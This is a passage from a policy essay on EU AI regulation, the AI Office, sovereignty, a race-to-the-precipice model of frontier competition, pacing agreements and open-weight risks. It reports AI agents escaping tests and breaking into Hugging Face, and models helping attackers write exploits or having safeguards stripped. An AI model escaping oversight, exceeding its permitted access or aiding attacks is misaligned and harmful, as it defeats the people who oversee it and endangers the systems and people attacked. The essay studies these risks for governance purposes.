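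Parliament and Council made parts of the Commission's proposal stricter. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal* reports that they restored a duty to register systems that companies consider exempt from the high-risk rules. The final law also gives companies four extra months, instead of the six the Commission had proposed, to start marking AI-made content from systems that were already on sale.

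They also widened the AI Office's powers. It alone now supervises most AI systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models, as well as AI in very large online platforms and search engines. To make a company cooperate, it can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover. Several governments, including Italy's and Germany's, had resisted this centralisation, according to MLex's *Can EU plans to centralize AI law enforcement endure pushback*. The change moves supervision of Mistral's chat assistant, for example, further from the French government and closer to the officials who promote European AI.

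The Omnibus includes one useful check on those officials. If a national authority has good reason to suspect that a company has broken the rules for AI systems, it can ask the AI Office to act. The office must reply within four months and give its reasons if it declines. A German authority could therefore make the office explain why it won't act against a French company's chatbot. The procedure does not cover the models underlying these systems.

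### Sovereignty, American pressure and ordinary lobbying

The pattern of changes suggests that general business lobbying and the missing standards explain the Omnibus better than either sovereignty or American pressure. The main delays and exemptions went to companies that use AI in hiring, machines and other products. According to Mondaq, the last big dispute in the negotiations was also about regulated products. If the main aim had been to help European model developers, the Omnibus would have reduced the duties for models. The same is true if the aim had been to satisfy Washington, since most frontier models are American, and in that case the Omnibus would hardly have given the AI Office more power over large online platforms.

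This evidence has limits. Competitiveness was a stated aim of the whole package, and the Commission wants competitive companies partly for the sake of sovereignty. The duties for models had also been in force for months when the Commission made its proposal, and suspending a duty is politically harder than postponing one.

American pressure is more likely to affect how the Commission enforces the law. Bruegel's *The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority* (2026) reports that the United States openly demanded concessions on digital regulation in return for relief from steel tariffs. In 2024 the Commission dropped sovereignty requirements from a planned certificate for cloud services after an American threat to shut European companies out of public contracts. There, American pressure weakened a sovereignty measure, so the two influences do not always work together. When the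 Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law in July 2026, Donald Trump said the EU would pay "a very big price", according to Soares.

As of March 2026, Bruegel had found no evidence that the Commission had enforced its digital laws wrongly, but outsiders can rarely tell when officials have decided not to open an investigation. Studies of other regulators give some reason for concern, including one cited by Bruegel which found that American bank regulators were 44.7% less likely to start enforcement actions against banks that lobbied them. The banks' own conduct may explain part of that difference, and supervising banks differs greatly from testing AI models. If the Commission were lenient towards American developers for the sake of trade, it would also struggle to be strict with Mistral, because the Act applies the same duties to both.

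The compute threshold, which France and Germany wanted to raise partly to help their own companies, will be a better test of sovereignty's influence than the Omnibus was. The Commission can change it through a delegated act, a kind of secondary law that takes effect unless Parliament or Council objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. A change that spared EUROPA could therefore pass with much less public debate than the Omnibus had. The present threshold is out of date, so raising it would not prove favouritism. It would be more suspicious if the Commission then failed to designate European models below the new threshold that showed dangerous capabilities in tests.

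### What the Commission gains from being close to developers

Defenders of the present arrangement can argue that a supervisor learns more from developers it works with. Officials who help a consortium train a large model see how long tests take, which safeguards fail and what a developer could easily hide. Bruegel gives a related reason for keeping enforcement of the AI Act inside the Commission: AI changes quickly, and the people drafting the next amendments need colleagues with experience of real cases.

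This is a good argument for hiring experienced engineers, but the supervisor can do that without promoting the companies it supervises. Since August the AI Office has been able to demand documents and access to models from any developer in the EU market, so it no longer depends on their goodwill. The models it learns about through EUROPA will also be well behind the frontier, and some of the most serious dangers may not yet appear in them.

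The Commission can also influence developers by attaching safety conditions to publicly funded computing time. It cannot do this with a developer that pays for its own chips. The strength of the conditions will depend on the Commission's willingness to stop supporting its own project when the developer breaks them.

The best reply to the critics is that the strictest duties have survived. European developers and two of the EU's most powerful governments tried to weaken or delay the rules for general-purpose models in 2023 and 2025, and largely failed both times. But those developers were small and far from the frontier. A developer backed by hundreds of billions of euros of public money would have much more influence, and governments would have far more to lose from regulating it strictly.

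### Proposals for separate supervision

According to PYMNTS, the Parliament's negotiators on the Act proposed a more independent AI Office, with its own legal personality, money and staff, accountable to Parliament and Council. Conservative members had opposed creating an agency. *The case for an EU AI Agency*, by DIGITAL SME, an association of small technology companies, supported it. The Commission instead set up the office within one of its own departments.

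Bruegel uses a simple game to explain how an independent enforcement agency could help. In the game, enforcing a rule against an American company is worth 3 to the EU and costs the United States 2, while a trade war would cost the EU 5. If the United States is certain to retaliate, enforcement leaves the EU with 3 − 5 = −2. Doing nothing leaves it with 0, so the Commission holds back. If an independent agency will enforce the rule regardless, the threat cannot change the decision, and retaliating only adds to America's losses. The weak point is the assumption that Washington would then give up, since a government may retaliate to please its voters or to frighten other countries.

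The same reasoning applies to pressure from within Europe. A minister who wants leniency for a home developer has little to offer an agency head who serves a fixed term and can be dismissed only for serious misconduct. However, the agency must be independent in fact. Bruegel cites research finding that independent competition authorities do better work, but that the benefit disappears where governments keep control in practice.

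Even so, Bruegel for now recommends an agency only for the EU's law on online platforms. It thinks the rules on AI are still changing too fast and the Commission would lose expertise it needs. The Act requires the Commission to consider an AI agency in 2029. The EU's new authority against money laundering, which Bruegel uses as a model, needs about four years from its creation to become fully operational. On that timetable, an AI agency could hardly be ready before 2033, long after the first gigafactories are due to open.

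Bruegel objects to taking the safety experts out of the Commission, but that is not a reason to keep them in the same office as the officials who support developers. The Commission could move the promotional units and the Expert Forum to another department by revising its 2024 Decision, without a new law. Virkkunen would still be responsible for both sides unless the president divided the portfolio, but the officials investigating a model would no longer share a director with those promoting it.

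Enforcement could also have its own funding. The Omnibus promises the AI Office adequate resources for enforcement but leaves the amount to the yearly budget. The EU's law on online platforms charges the largest platforms a supervisory fee of up to 0.05% of their yearly net income, but the AI Act has no such fee for model developers. Adding one would mean that enforcement no longer had to compete with promotion for funds. The fee would have to be based on turnover or computing power, because one based on net income would exempt developers that make a loss.

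The Commission could ask independent experts to evaluate EUROPA, as the Act already allows, and publish their main findings with its reasons for designating the model or not. This would cost little and let outsiders compare how the Commission treats the EU's own prize-winner with how it treats Mistral or OpenAI.

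## Whether another frontier developer makes the race more dangerous

Even a careful European developer could make a disaster more likely if American and Chinese companies hurried in response to a new rival. Inspecting the European developer would not let officials in Brussels control what its competitors do. This worry already affects the European debate. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht complains that safety advocates have mostly hesitated to support European compute and frontier models because these might add another party to the AI race.

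The argument against another developer has four premises:

1. Developers that compete closely cut safety work to stay ahead.
2. The European programmes would produce a developer close enough to the leaders to matter.
3. The leaders would respond by taking fewer precautions than they otherwise would.
4. This harm would outweigh any benefit to safety from having a European developer.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both made their promises to hold back dangerous models depend partly on what competitors do, which supports the claim that competition weakens safety. There is much less support at present for the claim that Europe would come close to the leaders, since its models are probably more than six months behind and its public projects have far too little compute to catch up. How the leaders would respond to a stronger European developer is harder to judge, but a simple mathematical model helps.

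### The race model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. The model has five quantities:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, which chance sets anywhere between 0 and a maximum, *μ*.
- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
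- *μ* also measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When it is small, a weak team can win by dropping its precautions.
- *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds another team's success. At 0 it does not care who wins, and at 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Each team's score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own.

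The calculation is easiest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All *n* teams then choose the same safety level *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. With enmity *e*, winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, so the team gains *εse*/*μ*. It also adds a risk of disaster of *ε* in the cases where it would have won anyway, an expected loss of *ε*/*n*. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = *μ*/(*en*), and teams choose complete safety if that figure exceeds 1, so more teams or more enmity mean less safety.

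The formulas in the paper give the following chances of disaster when *μ* is 1 and *e* is 0.5.

| Number of teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 63% | 53% |
| 4 | 50% | 68% | 61% |
| 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

With these numbers, a third team raises the risk by 7 to 33 percentage points and a fifth by 4 to 10. But if each team knows only its own capability and *μ* is 4, a third team lowers the risk from 4.7% to 3.1%. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

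The race is more dangerous when teams know where they stand, because a team that doesn't know has less reason to take risks. Real developers know much about each other's published models from public tests, but less about models kept for internal use. Their situation therefore lies between the last two columns.

When every team knows all the capabilities, the number of teams matters only through the gap between the best two, which the paper calls *Δ*. To overtake the leader, the second team would have to choose a safety level just below *s* − *Δ*, where *s* is the leader's. This would be worth about *s* − *Δ* to it, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The second team gives up once the two are equal, which happens when

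*s* = *Δ*/*e*.

The leader can therefore take more safety precautions when it is further ahead or when the second team is less concerned about losing. Once the gap is as large as *e*, the leader can be completely safe.

### Four possible European entrants

Suppose the leading American developer has a capability of 2.0, the next has 1.7, and enmity is 0.6. The gap is 0.3, so the winner's safety is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. A European developer then joins the race.

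| European developer | Capability | Gap between the top two | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.3 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Far behind | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Close second | 1.9 | 0.1 | 0.17 | 83% |
| Narrowly ahead | 2.1 | 0.1 | 0.17 | 83% |
| Clearly ahead | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.83 | 17% |

The pattern in these results is more useful than the percentages, which are not forecasts because nobody can measure enmity or put safety and capability on one scale. A European developer makes no difference if it is far behind, but makes the race much more dangerous if it comes close. It makes the race safer only if its capability exceeds 2.3, which would give it a larger lead than the American leader had before. A developer that catches up gradually would have to pass through the whole dangerous range first.

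In the model, how safely the leading developer acts depends on the size of its lead and not on its values. A European leader with a narrow lead would therefore cut as many corners on safety as an American one with the same lead.

A European developer in close second place could be harmless if it felt less enmity towards the leader. If it minded an American success only a third as much as the American rivals mind each other's, its *e* would be 0.2, and the leader could keep its safety at 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. Europeans and Americans are allies, which might justify a low figure. But the wish for a European model comes largely from fear of what a foreign winner would do with its power, so the governments most eager to fund a developer may also mind losing the most.

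The number of developers can be a misleading measure of how dangerous the race is. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, and Leicht's proposed $500 billion project would absorb teams from Mistral and Cohere. Such a merger would reduce the number of developers, but it would increase the danger if it turned two developers far behind the leader into one close behind it.

Defenders of a European developer can reply that the race is already so tight that one more competitor hardly matters. The model partly supports this. If the two American leaders were only 0.06 apart, the chance of disaster would already be 90%, and a European developer halfway between them would raise it to 95%. But the reply works only if the leaders have already given up nearly all the precautions that slow them down. They still test AI models for months and hold some back, so they probably have more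 precautions they could drop.

### What the model leaves out

A developer far behind the leader can still cause harm, because criminals can misuse a weaker AI model and a weaker agent can break into other people's systems. A developer with Mistral's safety record would add some danger of this kind even if its rivals ignored it. The race model leaves this danger out because only the winner can cause a disaster in it.

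Safety also does not always slow a developer down. A commenter in *AI arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that teams need some kinds of safety to make their AI effective in the real world. For example, a coding agent that deletes its customers' files will not sell. Customers notice such failures quickly, but they have less reason to pay for precautions against a rare catastrophe that would mostly hurt other people.

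The same commenter suggested adding a government regulator, which changes the result for Europe. Suppose EU law required the European developer, a close second, to keep its safety level at 0.6 or higher but did not bind the Americans. To overtake an American leader with a safety level of 0.5, the European developer would have to go below 0.4, which would be illegal. The leader would then have to worry only about its American rival, and the chance of disaster would return to 50%. If the same minimum applied to everyone, the leader could set its safety level at 0.7 and still beat the European developer, and the risk would fall to 30%.

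Strict, credible rules for Europe's own developer could therefore remove most of the harm that the race argument predicts, even without American cooperation. The rules would have to cover unreleased models and defence models, where EU law is uncertain or does not apply. They would also make it harder for the European developer to win the race, so its backers would be under pressure to relax them whenever it came close to winning.

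The movement of researchers and methods between developers could make the race more or less dangerous. In the model, each team's capability is fixed and any team can choose how safe to be. But a new developer would have to recruit people who have already built frontier models, and many of them work at the companies with the most safety research. Hiring safety specialists away from Anthropic and giving them less time and computing power would reduce overall safety, while hiring from a careless company and publishing better testing methods could benefit everyone. Methods for making models more capable would spread in the same way, and would narrow the gap by helping followers more than the leader.

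The leaders also respond to their beliefs about a rival, which may be wrong. If the American leader in the example mistook a European developer with a capability of 1.0 for one with 1.9, it would needlessly cut its safety from 0.5 to 0.17. An announcement of hundreds of billions of euros could create such a belief long before Europe had a model. The American companies might instead watch only each other and China, as Europe's record would justify. Europe loses nothing here by making modest claims, and politicians who promise to win the race may cause some of the harm of adding a frontier developer without getting any of the benefits.

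### Von der Leyen's speeches

In her State of the Union speech on 10 September 2025, von der Leyen treated dependence as the main danger. She called for "Europe's independence moment", in which Europe would take control of the technologies that will fuel its economies (European Commission, *State of the Union 2025*, 2025). She said that others had used Europe's dependencies against it, and promised massive investment in digital and clean technology (Science|Business, *Europe's independence hinges on innovation, von der Leyen says*, 2025).

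A year later, on 16 September 2026, von der Leyen also warned the European Parliament about the models themselves. She said that models in development would allow hacking on a scale nobody had thought possible, and that adversaries would soon have them. She also worried about models that help to build more capable versions of themselves, and said the heads of the most advanced companies were telling the EU that it was "time to slow down on the self-recursive models". Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026) reports that she promised joint work on testing, verification and early warning with Canada, Britain and other partners.

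She also promised to invite the main frontier laboratories to discuss how the EU could support their efforts "to pace the frontier". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a slowdown the week before, with support from Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI. The speech put her at odds with the American president, Donald Trump, who had dismissed the alarm about AI safety (Business Standard, *EU president backs AI slowdown, to invite frontier labs for talks*, 2026). Members of the European Parliament had mixed reactions. Sceptics noted that most leading developers are outside Europe (Euronews, *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU*, 2026).

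In the same speech she said that Europe needed more computing power and its own AI capabilities, particularly for national security. She promised new ways to combine public and private money for start-ups but gave no figures. Independence was still a main theme. Von der Leyen (2026) told Parliament in *State of the Union 2026 Address* that "only Europe can provide true sovereignty to Europeans".

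The two messages do not have to conflict, because using an existing model does not add a developer to the race. Much of the AI part of the speech was about using AI in factories, hospitals and farms, and she argued that Europe could come out ahead this way even if others built the leading models. Snabe, her envoy for industrial AI, had given the commissioners similar advice at a seminar on 4 September, according to 24 Chasa's *ЕС ще залага на изкуствен интелект, за да ускори икономическия растеж*, which draws on Politico.

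The conflict sharpened in the autumn. On 30 November von der Leyen said that Europe might be behind in building frontier models and that "we need to speed up here" (Yeni Şafak's *Von der Leyen urges Europe to accelerate AI adoption and tech sovereignty*). Three days later the French president, Emmanuel Macron, told a conference in Paris that Europeans could win the race and wanted to. Eight large companies promised joint projects there, including one by Mistral and ASML to develop computing capacity for cutting-edge models (Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026)).

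It is unclear whether the promised talks with the laboratories have taken place. The Commission's known contacts with them that autumn were mainly about supervision. On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped from tests, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. An agreement to slow down would need much better information than the Commission and the companies had.

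EU leaders held their first summit on AI in Dublin a week later. They heard from Mistral's Arthur Mensch and from Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who warns about the dangers of AI, but the agenda put competitiveness first, according to *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Brussels Times reports that the leaders agreed to discuss AI again on 5 February 2027.

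*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Brussels was considering a global deal on AI safety after the American midterm elections. At a meeting on 1 December, Hungary's technology minister urged the EU to start work on an international agreement, and his French and Estonian colleagues also supported more cooperation on safety. Germany's digital minister said at the same meeting that Europe needed to catch up with the leading developers (UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*).

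### What pacing does to a latecomer

Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of frontier capability so that safeguards can keep up. If it slows only the leaders, it helps Europe to catch up. The time this takes is roughly

months to catch up = gap in months ÷ (latecomer's speed − leaders' speed),

where a speed of 1 is the pace of the frontier without any agreement. Suppose a European developer is nine months behind. If it improves at speed 1 while an agreement holds the leaders to half that, it catches up in 9 ÷ 0.5 = 18 months. If the leaders stop completely, it needs nine. These figures are optimistic for Europe, because followers would have fewer new models to learn from. A European developer that itself managed only half speed would never catch leaders who were also moving at half speed.

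Whether European governments have reason to accept a limit therefore depends on its type. An equal limit on how fast every developer can advance would keep Europe behind for as long as it lasted, so European governments would have good reason to refuse it. A limit on how capable a model may be would at first bind only the leading developers, and Europe could keep improving until it reached the same limit.

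On 30 November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and raise that limit in steps, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

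OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed basing the limit on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that gives each actual next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. Better predictors score lower, so the limit would bar models from going below a set perplexity without approved safeguards.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He said relying on it would also push laboratories towards reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a program rewards its successes. This training can make a model much better at writing software or breaking into it without improving its predictions of ordinary text.

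Kaplan's objection applies to latecomers as well as leaders. A European model could stay within a general limit and still be dangerous in one field, such as hacking, where Mistral Large 4 did unusually well. An agreement would need separate tests for such abilities, and the EU's Code of Practice already requires some of these tests.

Even a well-measured limit on capability would shrink the leader's advantage towards zero as followers reached the limit. The required safeguards would protect everyone while the agreement held, but if it collapsed, the race would resume between developers who were almost level, which is the most dangerous situation in the model. A pacing agreement that lets Europe catch up therefore has to be harder to leave than one between a clear leader and distant followers.

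A strong European developer that stayed out of a pause agreement could also prevent the others from signing it. Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed a pause only if their well-resourced rivals stop too. Mistral is too small and too far behind to be a serious obstacle today, but a developer with hundreds of billions of euros could be one. The others could not assume it would take part, given the doubts of Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, about extreme risks.

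For now Meta is a much bigger obstacle to a slowdown than Europe. It plans to spend up to $145 billion on AI infrastructure this year, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejects a slowdown. He thinks market forces and the threat of lawsuits are better protection, and he has said that no rule should delay an American model by even a month, according to Știrile ProTV's *Ursula von der Leyen*. The same report says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are considering a joint body to write standards.

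The EU could support pacing without building anything. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei wants outside evaluators and an exemption from antitrust law, which normally limits agreements between competitors. The Commission enforces EU competition law, so it could tell developers which kinds of coordination it would allow. It should be careful, because MLex's *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* reports that leading developers also want industry to lead on safety standards. Developers could easily use an exemption for agreements about pace as cover for agreements about prices or for weaker rules.

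Von der Leyen could also promise now that any developer with substantial European public funding will accept the same limits as the leading developers once it catches up with them. Europe would give up little by promising this while it is far behind, and the promise would answer much of the argument that another developer makes the race more dangerous. The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026), which lists her initiatives, includes the meeting with the laboratories but no such commitment.

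### Whether a European model would buy influence over safety

Supporters of a European developer can argue that it would make the race less dangerous. States negotiate limits on weapons mainly with other states that have them. If Europe had a frontier developer, it could offer to slow down if others did, rather than only asking them to.

But a developer gains this bargaining power by becoming dangerous to the leaders. In the worked example, a distant European follower adds no danger but has nothing to give up, while a close second has much to offer because it has already raised the chance of disaster from 50% to 83%. If no agreement is possible without Europe and a successful one would remove the risk completely, building the developer reduces the overall risk only when the chance of an agreement is above 40%, since 83% × 0.6 is about 50%. If an agreement would only cut the risk to 25%, its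 chance would have to exceed 57%.

Those odds are hard to meet when the American president rejects the idea. Europe can also gain influence through its large market, ASML's machines, and its legal powers to demand information. Britain has no leading developer under its own control, yet its AI Security Institute tests American models before release. Although these alternatives give Europe no veto over American development, they avoid adding a competitor to the race.

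Leicht thinks middle powers have little influence over frontier development whichever of these tools they use. He expects the AI Act's enforcement to fail once it becomes a real burden, because American developers can draw on their government's support and their own economic weight. He argues that using a consumer market to shape foreign products works best when officials do it quietly, that AI is now too prominent for that, and that no American government would let Europeans dictate its policy. He wants safety advocates in middle powers to work instead on economic resilience, national strategy and defences against misuse.

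Events in 2026 mostly support his view of power. The US government settled the terms for restoring Fable 5 without Europe, and the Commission's main success with the laboratories has been getting information from them. But by September American companies were themselves asking for a slowdown, so outsiders have more room to help than his argument suggests. They can ask to join an effort that Anthropic and OpenAI already support, rather than trying to force one on them.

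Leicht calls the race argument a bad reason to oppose European compute, mainly because it asks a country to put a global mission before its own interests. That may explain why ministers ignore the argument, but it does not show that another frontier developer would be harmless. His best point for safety is that weakness has dangers too. Countries that feel threatened by AI might use their place in the chip supply chain to try to halt its development, and the resulting conflict could make everyone more reckless. He also accepts that middle powers in a position of strength might once again affect how others develop AI.

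### The dispute over "Europe 2031"

Some critics think that talk of a race misleads both sides. Much of this dispute concerns Europe 2031, a project whose scenario shows Europe becoming helpless because it depends on foreign models. It proposes quickly building many more data centres with American partners, on terms that keep the centres under European law and guarantee access to frontier AI.

The critics object that people who see AI development as a race rank everyone on a single scale and overlook advantages that do not raise Europe's rank. Europe has rich customers, skilled workers and strong industries, and it trades with both the United States and China. In the scenario, ASML becomes something for Washington to seize, though it could equally be Europe's strongest source of leverage. The critics also doubt that having more American chips and models in Europe would make it more independent.

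Their deeper objection is that the scenario needs several things to be true at once. AI must become powerful enough that an economy without the best model is ruined, even if it has a slightly weaker one, but not so powerful that it creates abundance for everyone or makes competition between countries irrelevant. The critics accept that this could happen but do not think it likely enough to justify reshaping Europe's laws and economy. They would rather see more work on slowing AI development worldwide, and they fear that a rush to build data centres would undermine that work.

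Defenders of the project reply that faster permits for data centres are separate from weaker AI rules, and that Europe can benefit from American AI even if American companies profit too. Most of the proposed data centres would run existing models rather than train new ones. They would add to the race mainly by giving American developers more compute, and only to the extent that those developers could not have built it elsewhere.

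The critics' point also applies to the race model. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the first team to finish gains something enormous, so each team will take risks to be first. If AI instead spreads through many competing products, coming second is not a catastrophe, and a European developer has less reason to take risks and gives other developers less reason to take them. This also weakens the case for building a European frontier model regardless of expense or risk.

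Commercial pressure would remain even if there were no point at which one developer wins the race. Developers compete for customers, investors and staff with every release. They also increasingly use their own models to develop the next ones, which could turn a small lead into a lasting one. The more this happens, the more the real contest resembles the one Armstrong and colleagues describe.

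## Open release and theft of European models

An agreement to slow down can bind the developers that sign it, but not others who obtain a model's weights through publication or theft. EUROPA, the consortium that won the Commission's model-building competition, has to publish its model's weights.

### Why European programmes favour open weights

Nobody can withdraw a model that users have already downloaded. The US government could cut Europeans off from Fable 5 in June 2026 because Anthropic had never handed over the weights. A less obvious advantage, according to AISI, is that the provider of an open model cannot change or retire the version in use. A hospital that has tested a model can keep using that exact version.

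Open weights also limit the damage if someone buys the developer. Baker (2026), in *Europe and Open Source AI*, gives the example of MySQL, a Scandinavian open-source database that the American company Oracle came to own. Its founders distrusted Oracle's plans, so they copied the code, as the licence allowed, and continued developing it as MariaDB. Users of an open European model could do something similar, but they would need engineers who know how the model was made. Baker, who co-founded the Mozilla project, warns that people who only download a model never gain that knowledge. She therefore wants anyone who adopts a Chinese open model to have an exit plan.

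The European Commission expects EUROPA's open model to help public authorities, scientists and businesses in fields such as manufacturing and health care. Any firm can adapt an open model, for example by retraining it on confidential data, without asking a foreign provider for permission. But open weights come without the security tools and support that closed providers sell with their models, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*. Many firms would struggle to hire the engineers they would need.

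Supporters also argue that the public should be able to use what it has paid for. The Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE) calls this principle "Public Money? Public Code!", and its *EU Tech Sovereignty* (2026) welcomes the Commission's new open source strategy as a possible step towards it. The strategy, part of the European Commission's *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026), estimates that the EU spends €264 billion a year on IT, mostly on American proprietary products and services. It also promises support for open AI models with "appropriate safeguards", but few safeguards remain effective once a model is published.

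### What a developer gives up by publishing

The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, fix a safeguard for all users at once and switch the model off. AISI notes that the developer loses these options permanently once the weights are public. Training the model to refuse harmful requests still has some effect, but people who hold the weights can often undo this training easily. Thousands of altered models without safeguards already circulate, according to the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank.

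A recall would achieve little. The Commission can ask a developer to withdraw a dangerous model, and EUROPA could take down the official copy, but neither could delete the copies on other people's machines. Licences are also weak protection. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's models were used in Chinese military work although the licence prohibited it.

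Users can also weaken safeguards by accident. Özcan and colleagues describe research in which harmless-looking retraining did this, and standard tests often failed to detect it. A hospital that retrained EUROPA's model on its own records would need to repeat the safety tests. Researchers are trying to build safeguards that resist removal and to erase dangerous knowledge from trained models, but these methods were at an early stage in 2025.

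### How people have used open models in attacks

There is good evidence that open models can help attackers. CAISI (2026), the American government's AI testing centre, found that GLM-5.2, an open model Z.ai released in June, was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February. Its safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits, which are programs that use software flaws to attack systems. GLM-5.2 also refused none of the offensive hacking and sensitive biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

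It is harder to tell how much harm open models have added. The Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 found that Chinese state-linked groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI, according to OODA Loop. The groups mainly used open models such as DeepSeek's, but the researchers could not always identify the model. The OECD's *Chinese Hackers Double Cyberattacks Using DeepSeek AI* (2026) also mentions Claude Code and ChatGPT. Criminals on Russian-language forums have shown interest in GLM-5.2, although a security consultant told Axios that much AI-made malware was still poor.

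In one of the most detailed cases, a single hacker used two closed models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to break into at least 14 companies, according to Lawfare, so the developers' monitoring did not stop him in time. Seriously Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argues that he could now do the same with Qwen 3.6, an open model running on his own computer. No developer could then notice what he was doing.

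Newer open models have made defenders' work more urgent. In October Epoch AI reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users. Browser makers can shorten that delay, but many hospitals and factories cannot update their machines so quickly.

Open models help defenders as well. When OpenAI's escaped agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company tried to analyse the attack with closed frontier models, but their safeguards blocked the work because it looked like hacking. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The company worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, without sending sensitive data to anyone.

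In biology, the evidence comes from tests rather than attacks. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did. SaferAI estimated that the model was only a few months behind GPT-5.5, which OpenAI treated as highly capable in biology. But two expert reviews that Özcan and colleagues compared in 2025 agreed that making a weapon still took substantial scientific skill. Models have improved a great deal since then, so those reviews offer only limited reassurance.

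### Whether EUROPA's release would add risk

Publishing a dangerous model does little extra harm if anyone can already download a more dangerous one. This is the marginal-risk argument:

added risk = harm possible with all open models, including the new one − harm possible with the existing ones.

Baker recalls that in 2024 the NTIA, an American government agency, used this comparison and concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights.

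The argument works well for EUROPA. Its model needs at least 400 billion parameters, whereas Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Kimi K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 55 on Artificial Analysis' index at launch, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 (Willison, 2026). EUROPA has less computing power than OpenAI probably used for GPT-4, so it is very unlikely to come close.

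A smaller model could still appeal to criminals because it needs less hardware, but GLM-5.3 already meets that need with 320 billion parameters. EUROPA's most distinctive feature is its coverage of all 24 official EU languages, which could help fraudsters write convincing messages in Maltese or Estonian. The harm would be real but hardly catastrophic, and other models may already write these languages well enough.

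The answer could change for a stronger European model, or for one with an unusual speciality, because a model can have a dangerous skill that general rankings don't show. Z.ai deliberately trained GLM-5.3 on cyber tasks, and it scored 84.5% on a test of finding known software flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) recommends controlling particular high-risk capabilities rather than whole models. EUROPA could follow this advice by leaving out training in cyberattacks, which is unnecessary for uses such as a hospital assistant.

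The supply of stronger open models could also stop. Uren reports that in July Beijing was considering restricting their export, while American officials threatened sanctions against Chinese developers. Kimi K3.1 Pro is about as capable as the best closed models of September 2026. If no better open model appeared, a European developer nine months behind the frontier would match Kimi K3.1 Pro around June 2027. Each of its releases after that would give attackers capabilities that no earlier open model had.

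Small increases in risk can also add up across releases. If each new open model made successful attacks 3% more common than the last one did, every developer could call its own contribution small, but after ten releases attacks would be 34% more common (1.03^10 ≈ 1.34). A developer should therefore compare its model with those already public, not with those it expects rivals to publish soon.

Greater caution makes sense once a model reaches the level of ability at which closed developers begin to rely on monitoring and restricted access, because a published model has neither. OpenAI reached that level in biology with its ChatGPT agent in July 2025, and in cybersecurity with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. A European model of similar ability should be published only if testers, using a version that does not refuse requests, find no dangerous skill in which it beats the best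 open model. Even delaying publication helps in cybersecurity, because defenders can use the time to repair their systems. A delay of a few months would achieve much less in biology, where vaccines and other defences take longer to prepare. A model that gave untrained people substantial new help with a biological weapon should stay closed.

### Openness in proportion to demonstrated safety

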